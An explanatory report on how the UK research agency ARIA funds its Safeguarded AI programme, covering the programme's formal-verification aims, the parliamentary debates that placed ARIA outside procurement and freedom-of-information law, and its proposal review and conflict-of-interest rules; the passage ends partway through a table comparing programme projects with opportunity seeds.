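# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme solicits, selects and contracts the teams it funds

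## ARIA, the Safeguarded AI programme and the people it funds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds scientific research in the United Kingdom. Parliament created it through a 2022 Act and allowed it to back projects with a high chance of failure if success would matter a great deal. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme investigates how far mathematical proof can make the output of artificial intelligence trustworthy. To fund outside teams to do the research, ARIA publishes calls for proposals, chooses among the applicants and signs an agreement with each winner. This process is exempt from public procurement law and the Freedom of Information Act, which bind most UK public bodies.

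### An agency on the ARPA model

ARIA is modelled on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958. ARPA became known for hiring technical experts for a few years at a time and giving each of them a budget and wide discretion over how to spend it. The British government committed £800 million to ARIA. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) set out the features officials expected the agency to adopt. Each long-term programme would have a manager who brings together its separate projects and has significant autonomy, including over the form the funding takes. The agency would also tolerate failure. Officials expected it to achieve only a small fraction of its ambitious goals and hoped for useful by-products from the rest.

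ARIA calls these managers Programme Directors. They typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). A Programme Director starts from a written thesis about what ought to be possible and then, as ARIA describes the job, directs the review, selection and funding of a portfolio of projects that together should achieve it. Research councils, the older UK funders, usually rely on panels of academic reviewers to rank the proposals they receive. After making awards, the director continues to steer the projects and can cut failing ones or put more money into those that are working. Kathleen Fisher, who ran programmes at DARPA before becoming ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, told prospective directors in *Become an ARIA Programme Director* (2026) that they did not need a fully formed plan to apply.

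ARIA has a small staff for the amount of money it handles. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 86 staff, 15 programmes and £514.1 million of research agreements in force on 31 March 2026. ARIA spent £152.3 million in 2025–26 against a limit of £183.9 million, and it considers such an underspend normal for a funder that expands or stops projects as results come in.

Three government departments have been responsible for ARIA in turn. The business department sponsored the Act, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was still ARIA's sponsor when the annual report went to Parliament in July 2026. By September the role had passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to a Commons committee about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had taken a job at the AI company Anthropic and then resigned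 from ARIA. The minister agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November, provided he kept out of decisions that might favour Anthropic disproportionately.

### Creators

ARIA calls any person or team it funds a Creator; US agencies use the word "performer". *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) explains that Creators include entrepreneurs, students and senior academics, and that ARIA can fund a company, a group or an individual. Most Creators work within a programme, as part of a coordinated set of projects. Others hold an opportunity seed, a smaller, less structured grant for an early idea.

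Universities received 38.3% of the research money that ARIA awarded across all its programmes in 2025–26. Non-profit organisations received 28.5%, companies 21.4%, public sector organisations 11.5% and individuals 0.3%. About a seventh of the total went abroad.

Safeguarded AI's first large group of Creators drew more heavily on universities. ARIA chose 22 teams in 2024 to work on the programme's mathematical theory, and universities host 16 of those that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn. The other six are two independent researchers, the company Hashberg and three research organisations. One of these organisations, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, is a non-profit founded because of the funding, and another, the Topos Institute, opened a UK office for the same reason. Later Creators also came from industry. One of them, the start-up HASH, interviewed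 more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where AI with safety guarantees would be useful to them.

### What Safeguarded AI tries to do

The programme relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, such as a piece of software, meets a precise written specification. A small trusted program can check the proof step by step, so the result holds for every case the specification covers, not just the cases someone thought to test.

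The technique works, but it has been slow and expensive. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme that Fisher created. Its formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attack by hired hackers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for the proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

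For an electricity grid, for example, engineers with help from AI write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it, such as a limit on how much a new controller may increase the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI system then designs the controller and produces a certificate, which is compact evidence that the controller meets the specification within the model. Finding a certificate can take enormous computing effort, but checking one takes little, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. They still have to trust the model and the specification, because even a flawless proof gives no protection if the model describes the grid poorly. Ammann accepts that human scrutiny has to concentrate on these two parts.

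The purpose of this method has changed since the programme began. The first thesis, from early 2024, proposed demonstrating such a "gatekeeper" in business and safety-critical settings to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind one. Ammann's version gives up on timely international agreement and aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The budget is still £59 million, and the programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027.

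### The technical areas and their two numberings

ARIA divides its programmes into technical areas (TAs), each with its own aim and budget (ARIA, 2024). Safeguarded AI has had two sets of TAs. The first set had three, with machine learning as TA2 and applications as TA3. ARIA (2025) invited teams to apply for TA2 in spring 2025 and cancelled the area in November. The 2026 thesis renumbered applications as TA2.

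| Numbering | Technical area | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | TA1 (scaffolding) | A common language and platform for models and specifications, and for checking proof certificates | Continues with a wider scope as TA1 (tooling) |
| Original, 2024 | TA2 (machine learning) | The machine-learning parts needed to turn frontier AI into a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
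| Original, 2024 | TA3 (applications) | Trials of the gatekeeper in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Became TA2 (applications), with a new focus |
| Present, 2026 | TA1 (tooling) | An open-source toolkit with which many AI agents can produce formally verified work | Fully funded by May 2026 |
| Present, 2026 | TA2 (applications) | Demonstrations on critical systems, cybersecurity first | Open to applications in December 2026 |

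"TA2" in a document of 2024 or 2025 therefore means machine learning, and in the 2026 thesis it means applications.

TA1 has four parts, which kept their numbers. TA1.1 develops the theory, namely mathematical languages that can describe software, physical processes and uncertainty together. Ammann compares its highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which most modern databases are based. TA1.2 turns the theory into infrastructure, chiefly a store for models and proofs that many AI agents can use at once and that can reject entries without a valid proof. TA1.3 develops the interfaces people use to write specifications and audit the agents' work. TA1.4 brings in economists, lawyers and other social scientists to work on questions such as who should decide how much risk a specification allows.

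### Who has directed it

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", designed the programme and led it for almost three years. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and later worked at Twitter. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, joined him as Scientific Director in August 2024.

Nora Ammann succeeded davidad as Programme Director around the start of April 2026. He posted a thread about his departure on 1 April, according to the show notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. On 30 April ARIA described the handover as recent. Ammann had co-founded and run PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, and wrote in July 2024, in *New executive team and board PIBBSS*, that she was leaving it to become Safeguarded AI's Technical Specialist. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, she had in effect been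 running the programme alongside davidad before she became Programme Director. davidad stayed on as Technical Advisor.

The programme has also moved between ARIA's opportunity spaces, which are broad themes that the agency considers important, neglected and ready for progress. Each space can hold several programmes. Safeguarded AI began in Mathematics for Safe AI and was still there in June 2026. By November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed it under Trust Everything, Everywhere, which already held Scaling Trust, Alex Obadia's programme on how AI agents can negotiate and check each other's claims.

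### Grants and purchases

ARIA can support research through grants, loans, investments and prizes, and it can attach whatever conditions it thinks fit. It can also buy things. A funder gives a grant towards work that the recipient proposes to do and expects science or the public to benefit, whereas a buyer pays a supplier for a defined service for its own use.

Safeguarded AI involves both. In February 2026 ARIA gave Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, a six-month grant of £186,017 under the programme (ARIA, *Procurement Pipeline*, 2026). Two members of the team that runs the programme work for Pace, a company that sells programme management services to ARIA. ARIA paid Pace about £452,000 for such services across the agency in the first three months of 2026, counting only invoices above £25,000.

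The distinction is harder to see in ARIA's published lists, because the headings show the type of agreement and some research is listed under "contract". On 9 July 2025 Zeroth Research received a Safeguarded AI grant of £994,424 for 15 months. A day later the Manufacturing Technology Centre received £99,975 for three months under the same programme. ARIA (2025) recorded both as research and development awarded through a competition, but listed the second as a contract.

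### What the two laws ordinarily require

Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, a public body that buys goods, services or building works above a set value (roughly £140,000 for most services that a central government department buys) must normally advertise the contract on a public website and hold a competition. It has to announce its criteria in advance, treat bidders alike unless a real difference between them justifies otherwise, and choose the tender that best meets the criteria. It then explains its marking to the bidders and in most cases waits at least eight working days before signing. A losing bidder who thinks the body broke the rules can go to court, and a claim made within the waiting period blocks the signature until the court lifts the block or the case ends. The body can skip the competition only on grounds listed in the Act, such as extreme urgency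 or the lack of any other possible supplier. Grants, such as those a research council awards to universities, fall outside these rules because the funder is not buying anything. The Act also exempts many contracts for research and development that serve the public benefit. ARIA's exemption can therefore make a difference only where ARIA would otherwise have been buying. ARIA has still sometimes used the government's tender website, where it advertised its £3.4 million call for TA1.4.

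The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone, anywhere, the right to ask a public authority for recorded information it holds, without giving a reason. The authority has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and, if it does, to release it or cite an exemption. Some exemptions are absolute, but others, including the one for commercial interests, apply only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and the authority may need extra time to weigh the two. It can also refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer if it is part of central government, or £450 for most other bodies. A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure, and either side can appeal from there to a tribunal. Authorities must also publish certain kinds of information without being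 asked. At a research funder under the Act, a rejected applicant or a journalist could ask for the scores, the reviewers' comments or the emails behind an award. The funder might withhold some of them, but it would have to give its grounds and defend them if challenged.

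## 2021 to 2023: How ARIA was placed outside procurement and freedom-of-information law

Ministers wanted ARIA outside both procurement law and the Freedom of Information Act, and Parliament agreed in the 2022 Act that created the agency. Procurement law covers public bodies by a general description, so the 2022 Act had to exclude ARIA by name. The Freedom of Information Act mostly applies to a list of bodies, so ministers only had to leave ARIA off the list. The opposition parties focused mostly on freedom of information, and lost the closest vote on it by a margin of eight.

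### The policy statement and the Bill

The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 2 March 2021 and published a policy statement later that month. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy summarised the statement as a set of design principles centred on ARIA's independence and focus on high-risk research. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, presented the plan to MPs on 23 March at the Bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles. He told them that exemption from public contracting rules would let ARIA buy research services and equipment much as a private company does. He did not mention freedom of information in his opening speech, according to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021).

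Kwarteng also said that the Bill contained a commitment to audit ARIA's procurement. By December 2021 ministers were listing an annual independent audit of procurement among ARIA's safeguards, but the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) does not require one. Schedule 1 does require ARIA to keep accounts, which the head of the National Audit Office examines and certifies every year, and to write an annual report for Parliament.

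Ed Miliband, replying for Labour, supported the Bill but objected mainly that ARIA had no set mission. He cited the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had warned that the agency would dilute its impact unless it focused on one or a few missions. He also pointed out that DARPA was subject to freedom-of-information law. Kwarteng had already told another MP that he had never called ARIA an exact copy of DARPA, but ministers later used the comparison when it supported their case.

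### The case for free purchasing

Lord Callanan, the business minister who took the Bill through the House of Lords, gave the fullest defence of the procurement exclusion at the report stage on 14 December 2021. According to Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021), he argued that traditional research funders make grants, which were already outside procurement rules, while ARIA would commission research towards its own goals, which is closer to buying. ARIA might also need to hire investment advisers and technical consultants, or buy equipment that would attract research partners or speed up a project. Procurement law already exempted some research services, but Callanan wanted ARIA to have more freedom than that exemption gave.

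He also wanted ARIA to move quickly. He said the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, the rules then in force, could require a public body to put a contract out to open tender for up to two to three months, and some investments would not survive the delay. The minimum periods in the regulations were shorter, though a whole tender, including drafting and marking, may well take that long. Bidders in an open competition had to have at least 35 days, or 30 if they could submit electronically, and a body with an urgent need could cut this to 15. Public bodies also had to wait about ten days before signing.

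Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who moved the opposition's amendment, called the argument about commissioning circular. The kind of work Callanan had described was not unique to ARIA. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils, also commissions research services, and it has to follow procurement rules. A better argument would have been that commissioning would make up a far larger share of ARIA's work than of UKRI's, and that ARIA would have far fewer staff to run tenders.

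Baroness Chapman, for Labour, had raised the risk of cronyism at an earlier stage. Callanan replied that the exclusion would leave purchasing to ARIA's leaders and programme managers, at arm's length from ministers. This gives some protection against a minister steering a contract to a friend, but none against an ARIA employee doing the same, and the Act contains little to address that second risk. It allows ministers to make regulations about conflicts of interest among ARIA's members (its board) and the members of its committees. Programme Directors, who recommend which projects to fund, are staff, so those regulations would not cover them unless they also sat on a committee.

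Callanan's remaining argument was that DARPA has a similar freedom. He was partly right. Since 1989 Congress has allowed the agency to use "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most US government contract rules. But DARPA also signs ordinary procurement contracts, which follow the federal rules, and even when it funds a prototype through an other transaction, US law requires competition as far as practicable. DARPA has to show that a project qualifies for this type of agreement, whereas Parliament exempted ARIA as a whole, for everything from mathematics to office cleaning. Clement-Jones conceded more than he needed to when he accepted that DARPA is not subject to procurement rules.

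### The argument over freedom of information

Ministers worried about the work of answering information requests, and about what the prospect of disclosure would do to scientists' willingness to take risks.

Callanan expected ARIA to employ people "in the tens" and to attract far more curiosity than a body of that size normally would. Chi Onwurah, for Labour, had tried to estimate the number of freedom-of-information requests when a Commons committee examined the Bill on 22 April 2021. She said UKRI received about 300 requests a year (371 in 2020) and did not track what they cost. ARIA would spend between 1% and 2% as much as UKRI, so in proportion it might receive three to six. Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021) records the exchange, in which the Conservative MP Aaron Bell objected that interest in ARIA would not scale with its budget. He was surely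 right, and Onwurah agreed that her estimate was not rigorous, but she thought any extra interest would fade after two or three years. Neither Callanan nor Amanda Solloway, the minister on the Commons committee, offered an alternative figure.

For comparison with DARPA, Onwurah quoted the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, which had reported that DARPA received 48 freedom-of-information requests in 2019. DARPA had a budget of $3.5 billion in 2021, according to a House of Lords briefing on the Bill, whereas ARIA's £800 million was meant to last several years.

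Callanan rejected the comparison because American requesters may have to pay. He told peers that they must consider paying fees of up to $25, and more by agreement. When Lord Browne of Ladyton challenged him, he said that a fee would apply in most cases, with some exemptions. His account of US law was misleading. Journalists, educational institutions and non-commercial scientific institutions pay only for copying, and their first 100 pages are free. Most other private requesters get the same free pages and two hours of free searching. An agency can also waive the charges if disclosure would serve the public interest. Clement-Jones overstated the exemptions when he said that in practice only commercial requesters pay, since an ordinary citizen can be charged for a long search. But fees are unlikely to explain why DARPA gets only about one request a week, and the British Act has its own cost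 limit, which restricts expensive requests.

The figure of 48 is still weak evidence about ARIA. Requesters in the two countries may behave differently, and ARIA's best-known backer was Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser, whom British journalists wrote about constantly. ARIA might well have received many requests in its first few years, but they would not necessarily have overwhelmed it. Clement-Jones noted that even Cummings, giving evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, had not identified the Freedom of Information Act as an obstacle to ARIA's success.

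The argument about risk-taking came from Philip Bond, a professor at the University of Manchester who gave evidence on the Bill. He suggested that people who are asked to take risks find it psychologically easier if they do not feel closely watched. Conservative members in both Houses quoted him alongside Tony Blair, whose government passed the Freedom of Information Act and who later regretted it. Blair's complaint was about government, where he thought people weighing a difficult decision would become very cautious if their frank conversations might later become public.

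The Act already allows for much of this. A public authority can withhold information if disclosure would inhibit free and frank advice, prejudice commercial interests or damage a research programme whose results it means to publish. Solloway answered that staff would still have to process a request even if an exemption applied, which is true but is again a point about workload. If ARIA could withhold a scientist's half-formed idea, the scientist would have much less reason to fear a request for it. Some fear would remain, because none of the three exemptions is absolute and nobody can be sure in advance how a regulator will weigh the public interest.

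Onwurah cited counterexamples. DARPA's deputy director had said that oversight was important to his agency's success. Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, Sweden's Vinnova and the French national research centre are all subject to their countries' information laws. Tabitha Goldstaub, another witness, said that Google's research laboratory X had started in secret to protect people from feelings of failure, but had then learned that openness brought more trust and collaboration. These examples show that agencies doing similar work have operated under information laws, but they do not measure how information requests affect high-risk research.

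The Information Commissioner's Office, which would have handled freedom-of-information complaints about ARIA, wanted the agency to be subject to requests. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, told the Lords in November 2021 that the office had strongly advocated this in a briefing to him, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. The association, which represents news publishers and so has its own interest in access, campaigned for the same change. The Campaign for Freedom of Information complained that ARIA would spend hundreds of millions of pounds and be less accountable to the public than a parish council.

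Stansgate argued that secrecy would harm ARIA, because the agency had permission to fail and the public would be slower to forgive its failures if it seemed to be hiding things. Clement-Jones suspected that the minister, Callanan, simply disliked freedom-of-information law. At an earlier sitting Callanan had called it "truly malign" and complained of civil servants who did nothing but respond to fishing expeditions. In December he assured peers that the government's reasons were specific to ARIA and would not extend to other new public bodies. He also promised that ARIA would publish some information about its funding without being asked.

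### The amendments and the votes

The opposition tried at four stages to bring ARIA under one law or both.

| Date | Stage | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2021 | Commons committee | Add ARIA to the list in the Freedom of Information Act | Lost, 5 to 9 |
| 7 June 2021 | Commons report | Make ARIA a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act | Lost, 263 to 364 |
| November 2021 | Lords Grand Committee | Several amendments to apply one law or both | None adopted |
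| 14 December 2021 | Lords report | Make ARIA a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act | Lost, 126 to 134 |
| 14 December 2021 | Lords report | Apply the Public Contracts Regulations to ARIA | Not put to a vote |

*Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021), a page on the vote-tracking site TheyWorkForYou, gives totals for the June vote that differ by one on each side from UK Parliament's record.

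The November amendments had little chance of passing, because a Lords Grand Committee does not hold votes and can change a Bill only if nobody objects. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* lists them. Chapman's main amendment would have applied both laws to ARIA in a single clause. UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2021) shows that its supporters split it into two amendments for the December debate, which let them vote on freedom of information alone. Chapman said that was Labour's priority. Baroness Noakes, a Conservative, pointed out that the procurement amendment would have contradicted a later part of the Bill and overlooked the separate Scottish regulations. Clement-Jones never moved that amendment, so the Lords did not vote on the procurement exclusion at that stage.

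Peers voted mainly along party lines in December. UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021) lists 64 Labour peers and 48 Liberal Democrats in favour of the amendment and 115 Conservatives against. The independent crossbenchers split 11 to 8 against it. One of the eight in favour was Lord Morse, a former head of the National Audit Office. Callanan had just cited that office's audits as a reason ARIA did not need freedom of information.

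### How the law excludes ARIA

The procurement exclusion is in paragraph 17 of Schedule 3 to the 2022 Act. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 imposed duties on "contracting authorities", a term that covered the state, local authorities and other bodies set up to meet public needs and mainly financed or controlled by the state. ARIA fits that description, but paragraph 17 added it to the definition's existing exception for the Queen in her private capacity. *Public Contracts Regulations* sets out both this amendment and the second part of the paragraph, which did the same for the Scottish regulations. The Act became law on 24 February 2022, but paragraph 17 did not take effect until 25 January 2023.

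Parliament then replaced the 2015 regulations with the Procurement Act 2023, so ARIA needed a new exclusion. ARIA meets the Act's broad definition of a public authority, but section 2(5)(c) lists it as an "excluded authority", which means it is not a contracting authority. Since the Act's main duties fall on contracting authorities, ARIA has no legal duty to advertise a contract of any kind or value, hold a competition for it or wait before signing it.

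The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover ARIA, although no equivalent provision exempts it. The Act applies to a body if it appears in Schedule 1, if a minister designates it by order, or if it is a company wholly owned by the public sector. Schedule 1 names some bodies individually and covers others by class, such as government departments. ARIA is not named in the schedule and is not a department, no minister has designated it, and it does not meet the Act's test for a publicly owned company.

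Several other laws borrow the 2000 Act's definition of a public authority for purposes unrelated to information requests, so leaving ARIA out of the Act would have left it out of those laws too. The government therefore added ARIA to them one by one. ARIA counts as a public authority under data protection law, which means it has to appoint a data protection officer. It also counts as one under the tax rules for people who work through their own companies.

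A minister could reverse this exclusion without a new Act of Parliament. Under section 4 of the 2000 Act, a minister can add a body to Schedule 1 by order if legislation created the body and the government appoints at least some of its members. ARIA meets both conditions.

The exclusion covers only requests made to ARIA. Solloway told the Commons committee that government departments and universities would still answer requests about their dealings with the agency. The UK universities in Safeguarded AI are therefore subject to freedom-of-information requests, though they can claim exemptions, while a start-up in the same programme is not. ARIA follows the separate regulations on environmental information, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025).

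### Grants, research services and other purchases

How much the procurement exclusion matters depends on what kind of award ARIA is making.

ARIA's exemption from procurement law makes no difference to a true grant, which falls outside that law whichever public body gives it. However, a court may well treat an award as a purchase, even if both sides call it a grant, if the funder specifies the work, takes delivery of the results for its own use and pays only if they pass its tests.

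When a public body instead pays a company or a university to carry out defined research, the contract is for services, but it is often also exempt. The 2015 regulations applied to research services only if the public body paid the whole cost and kept the whole benefit for its own use. Schedule 2 of the 2023 Act has a similar exemption, and the government's guidance *Exempted Contracts*, updated in October 2025, explains its conditions. The research must produce a public benefit or be intended to produce one, and the contract must not include goods or works. The research can be fundamental research, applied research, experimental development or the making and testing of prototypes. It cannot extend to commercial production, such as designing the industrial process a factory will use to make the product.

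Much of what Safeguarded AI funds would pass this test. If ARIA paid a university to develop a mathematical language for describing physical systems, and the university published it for anyone to use, any other public body could sign the same contract without a competition. A contract that fails the test may still qualify for direct award, meaning an award without competition, which the 2023 Act allows for some prototypes and development work. The guidance describes this ground as wider than the research exemption, but an ordinary authority, unlike ARIA, would have to publish a notice before using it.

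ARIA's exclusion matters most for other purchases above the Act's financial thresholds, such as consultancy, computing, laboratory equipment and the programme management that ARIA buys from Pace. An ordinary public body would normally have to run a competition for these, or use a framework, which is a list of suppliers that have already competed for a place on it. The same would apply to contracts that combine research with equipment, if the two could reasonably be bought separately, and to research whose results ARIA wanted only for itself. The research exemption does not cover either.

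The 2023 Act lets any authority make some other purchases without a tender, such as renting an existing office, hiring staff or taking out a loan. It also exempts certain services from investment firms, so ARIA had less need of special treatment for investment advice, one of Callanan's examples, than he implied. Technical consultants and research equipment, which he also cited, were better examples.

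Another benefit to ARIA, though harder to measure, is that it does not need to decide for procurement purposes whether an agreement is a grant or a purchase. An agreement may look partly like each, because it can set milestones and ARIA's Programme Directors can redirect or stop a project halfway through. An ordinary authority has to decide before signing, and risks a lawsuit if it gets this wrong. Callanan came close to this argument when he said he wanted ARIA to be able to tailor its contracts to its research.

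### What a rejected bidder loses

Under the 2023 Act, an authority owes its procurement duties to the suppliers who compete, and a supplier can enforce them in the High Court. Before the contract is signed, the court can cancel the authority's decision and order a new one. Afterwards, the court can award damages and, for some serious breaches, set the contract aside. The supplier generally has 30 days to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the problem.

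A company that loses a contract with ARIA has none of these rights. But a team that fails to win a research council grant cannot use the procurement remedies either, and neither can a bidder for an exempt research contract elsewhere. The exclusion removes rights only from people who compete to sell ARIA the things that procurement law would otherwise cover.

ARIA's decisions are still open to judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. ARIA has only the powers its Act gives it, and the Act does not exclude review by the courts. Elsewhere in the December debate, Callanan opposed a duty to consider climate change when choosing projects, partly because the courts could then review the judgments involved in ARIA's work. The Act does require ARIA to have regard to the benefit of the United Kingdom, and courts can review its compliance with that duty in the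 same way. An applicant could also argue that a decision-maker was biased, that ARIA had departed from its published process without good reason, or that its decision was irrational.

Such a claim would be harder to win than a procurement case. Judges do not re-mark proposals, and section 3 of the 2022 Act expressly allows ARIA to give weight to projects that are likely to fail, so an applicant would struggle to show that an odd-looking choice was irrational. If ARIA was simply buying a service, a court might regard the decision as commercial and decline to intervene unless there was something like fraud, bad faith or a breach of statute. The claimant needs the court's permission to proceed and must act promptly, within three months at most. Starting a procurement case can block the contract from being signed, but here the claimant would have to ask for a separate order. A claimant who wins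 usually gets a fresh decision and rarely gets damages.

Two other routes are narrower. An award that gives a business an advantage over its competitors may be a subsidy, which a competitor can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review. Schedule 3 of the 2022 Act also put ARIA under the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration when an MP passes on a complaint. The Ombudsman cannot normally look into contracts and other commercial transactions, so this route is more useful to someone refused a grant than to a losing supplier.

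Each exclusion makes the other worse for a bidder who suspects unfair treatment. Procurement law would have entitled the bidder to an explanation of the marking, and freedom-of-information law would have given it a way to ask for the emails. Without either, it may have to decide whether to sue based on whatever ARIA chooses to tell it. Once a judicial review begins, ARIA has to be candid with the court about how it reached its decision, but the claimant needs an arguable case to get that far. ARIA's papers are public records, and those worth keeping go to the National Archives, normally within 20 years, but this is unlikely to help a bidder, because the time limit for judicial review is three months.

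## 2023 to 2024: How projects are selected and what funded teams sign

Procurement law does not govern how ARIA chooses research teams, so the agency wrote its own rules. Experts score the proposals, but a Programme Director decides which ones to recommend, and ARIA's chief executive must approve the choice. Winning universities sign a standard grant agreement that covers all their eligible costs and lets them keep what they invent. ARIA refuses to negotiate the terms, and it can end a grant with 60 days' notice without giving a reason.

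### From concept paper to award

ARIA set out how it reviews proposals for its programmes in a June 2024 document (ARIA, 2024). The footer on each page reads "Not for public distribution", but ARIA put the document on its website and was still directing applicants to it in May 2026. The standard process has two stages, although ARIA sometimes skips the first.

Applicants first submit a concept paper of no more than three pages. An ARIA employee checks who the applicant is, looks for national security risks and conflicts of interest, and rejects papers that break format rules such as the page limit. A technical member of staff then rejects anything clearly outside the scope of the call, and the Programme Director reviews those decisions. The director and at least one reviewer from outside ARIA assess the remaining papers against the criteria in the call. At least one of these assessors must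 work in the UK, so that someone knows the research scene there.

The director recommends which applicants to encourage to submit a full proposal, with reasons, and the chief executive approves the list. Applicants whom ARIA does not encourage can still submit one. The concept paper is meant to spare people the work of writing a full proposal that has little chance of being funded.

ARIA's *Programme Call* (2024), its March guidelines for applicants, allows full proposals of up to ten pages. Applicants explain their idea and why it should work, list the technical risks and set out milestones. They also name the people who will do the work, not just the project's leader, and state how much time those people will give. ARIA discourages CVs. Outside the page limit, applicants submit a budget and a plan for commercialising the results, and they declare any conflict of interest they see with the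 Programme Director.

Staff repeat the screening and scope checks. The director and at least three other experts then review each proposal, and two of those three must come from outside ARIA. They meet to discuss the proposals, and the director can question applicants afterwards, in writing or in conversation.

The director next draws up a hypothesis of the optimal portfolio, ARIA's term for the set of projects that would work best together, and presents it at a formal selection meeting. The attendees, whom ARIA does not specify, test whether the review was fair and whether the projects serve the programme's objective. The director can change the selection in response, and the chief executive gives the final approval.

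By July 2026, ARIA had begun telling applicants that its staff may use generative AI as an additional reviewer. A member of staff must read and question the AI's output, and a human makes the final decision. External reviewers may not enter any part of an application into an AI tool.

### Scores and the director's choice

Reviewers score a proposal on each criterion and then give it an overall score. The overall score is not a sum or an average, so a reviewer can rate a proposal highly despite a poor mark on one criterion. ARIA wants reviewers to be able to do this because it expects proposals to "spike", or be excellent in some respects and weak in others.

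The Programme Director reads the reviewers' scores and comments, then recommends the portfolio that best serves the programme's goals, taking account of the diversity of the applicants and the benefit to the UK. No reviewer can advance or reject a proposal, no score counts as a pass or a fail, and ARIA does not ask reviewers to rank the proposals. ARIA's board members and advisers have no access to the proposals.

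An invented example shows why a director might pass over a higher-scoring team. Suppose a programme needs one mathematical language for uncertainty and another for physical processes such as the flow of electricity. The director has £6 million. Three teams ask for £3 million each, and reviewers score each proposal out of ten.

| Team | What it would develop | Overall score | Director's estimate of its chance of success |
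|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language for uncertainty | 9 | 50% |
| B | Language for uncertainty, by the same method as A | 8 | 50% |
| C | Language for physical processes | 6 | 30% |

A funder that chose by score alone would fund A and B, and the programme would have no chance of getting its language for physical processes. With A and C, it has a 15% chance of getting both languages (0.5 × 0.3, if the two projects succeed or fail independently). B would also be a poor backup for A, because it would probably fail for the same reason. The director can therefore justify recommending C over B.

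But a director who simply liked team C could give the same reason, and nobody could refute it by pointing to the scores. A critic would have to know the field well enough to ask whether the programme needs the second language, or whether C's chances are close to 30%. ARIA relies on those at the selection meeting and the chief executive to ask such questions, and the director has to justify the selection to them but not to the applicants or the public. A research council's panel normally produces a ranked list, which at least makes it obvious when the funder departs from it, but ARIA's reviewers do not.

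In May 2024 ARIA (2024) promised rejected applicants some feedback, which could range from general themes to comments on the individual application, depending on the number of applicants and how far they got in the process. By July 2026 it had stopped giving feedback on unsuccessful applications. It still encourages people who reapply to submit something materially different.

### Conflicts of interest

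ARIA's staff and their relatives cannot apply for its funding, and neither can an organisation that has one of them on its board or as a "person with significant control". In UK company law, that term usually means someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes.

A Programme Director who has a real or perceived conflict involving an applicant must stay out of decisions about that applicant. ARIA does not let the director see the proposal, and another Programme Director leads its evaluation. ARIA also checks external reviewers for conflicts and does not use anyone who has one. Ammann's cybersecurity call of May 2026 repeated the recusal rule and applied it to every reviewer as well as the directors.

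The rule is easy to apply to a business partner or a former student, but much harder to apply to the ordinary acquaintances of a director whom ARIA hired for knowing a field. The published process does not define a conflict. Suppose 30 teams apply in a narrow branch of mathematics. The director has recently written papers with members of six teams, and has met people from another 20 at conferences or at the workshops ARIA holds while it develops a programme. If only co-authors count, a second director evaluates six proposals, which is manageable. If acquaintances count too, the second director evaluates 26, and the director who designed the programme evaluates only four. ARIA is unlikely to intend that, so much depends on which relationships its staff treat as conflicts.

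Recusing the director from co-authors' proposals does not remove the conflict entirely. All 30 teams want the same money, so the director can still help a co-author's proposal by marking down its strongest rivals. The director is also supposed to choose projects that fit together, but cannot compare the six hidden proposals with the other 24. Somebody has to combine the two groups, and ARIA does not specify who. The second director could do it, but may be an expert in a different field, such as climate science or robotics.

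The external reviewers give some protection because they score proposals independently of the director. In a field this small, though, many of the people qualified to review will be applying themselves or will be close to someone who is. ARIA's staff also do not hold one-to-one meetings with applicants while a call is open, but researchers who attended the earlier workshops may still have a better idea than others of what the director is looking for. ARIA could avoid much of this by letting people outside the field decide, but it would then lose the expert judgement it wanted when it copied the ARPA model.

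### Opportunity seeds

Opportunity seeds, ARIA's small grants for early ideas outside its programmes, go through a shorter review. ARIA (2025) issued the second version of its rules for these grants in October 2025.

| | Programme project | Opportunity seed |
|---|---|---|
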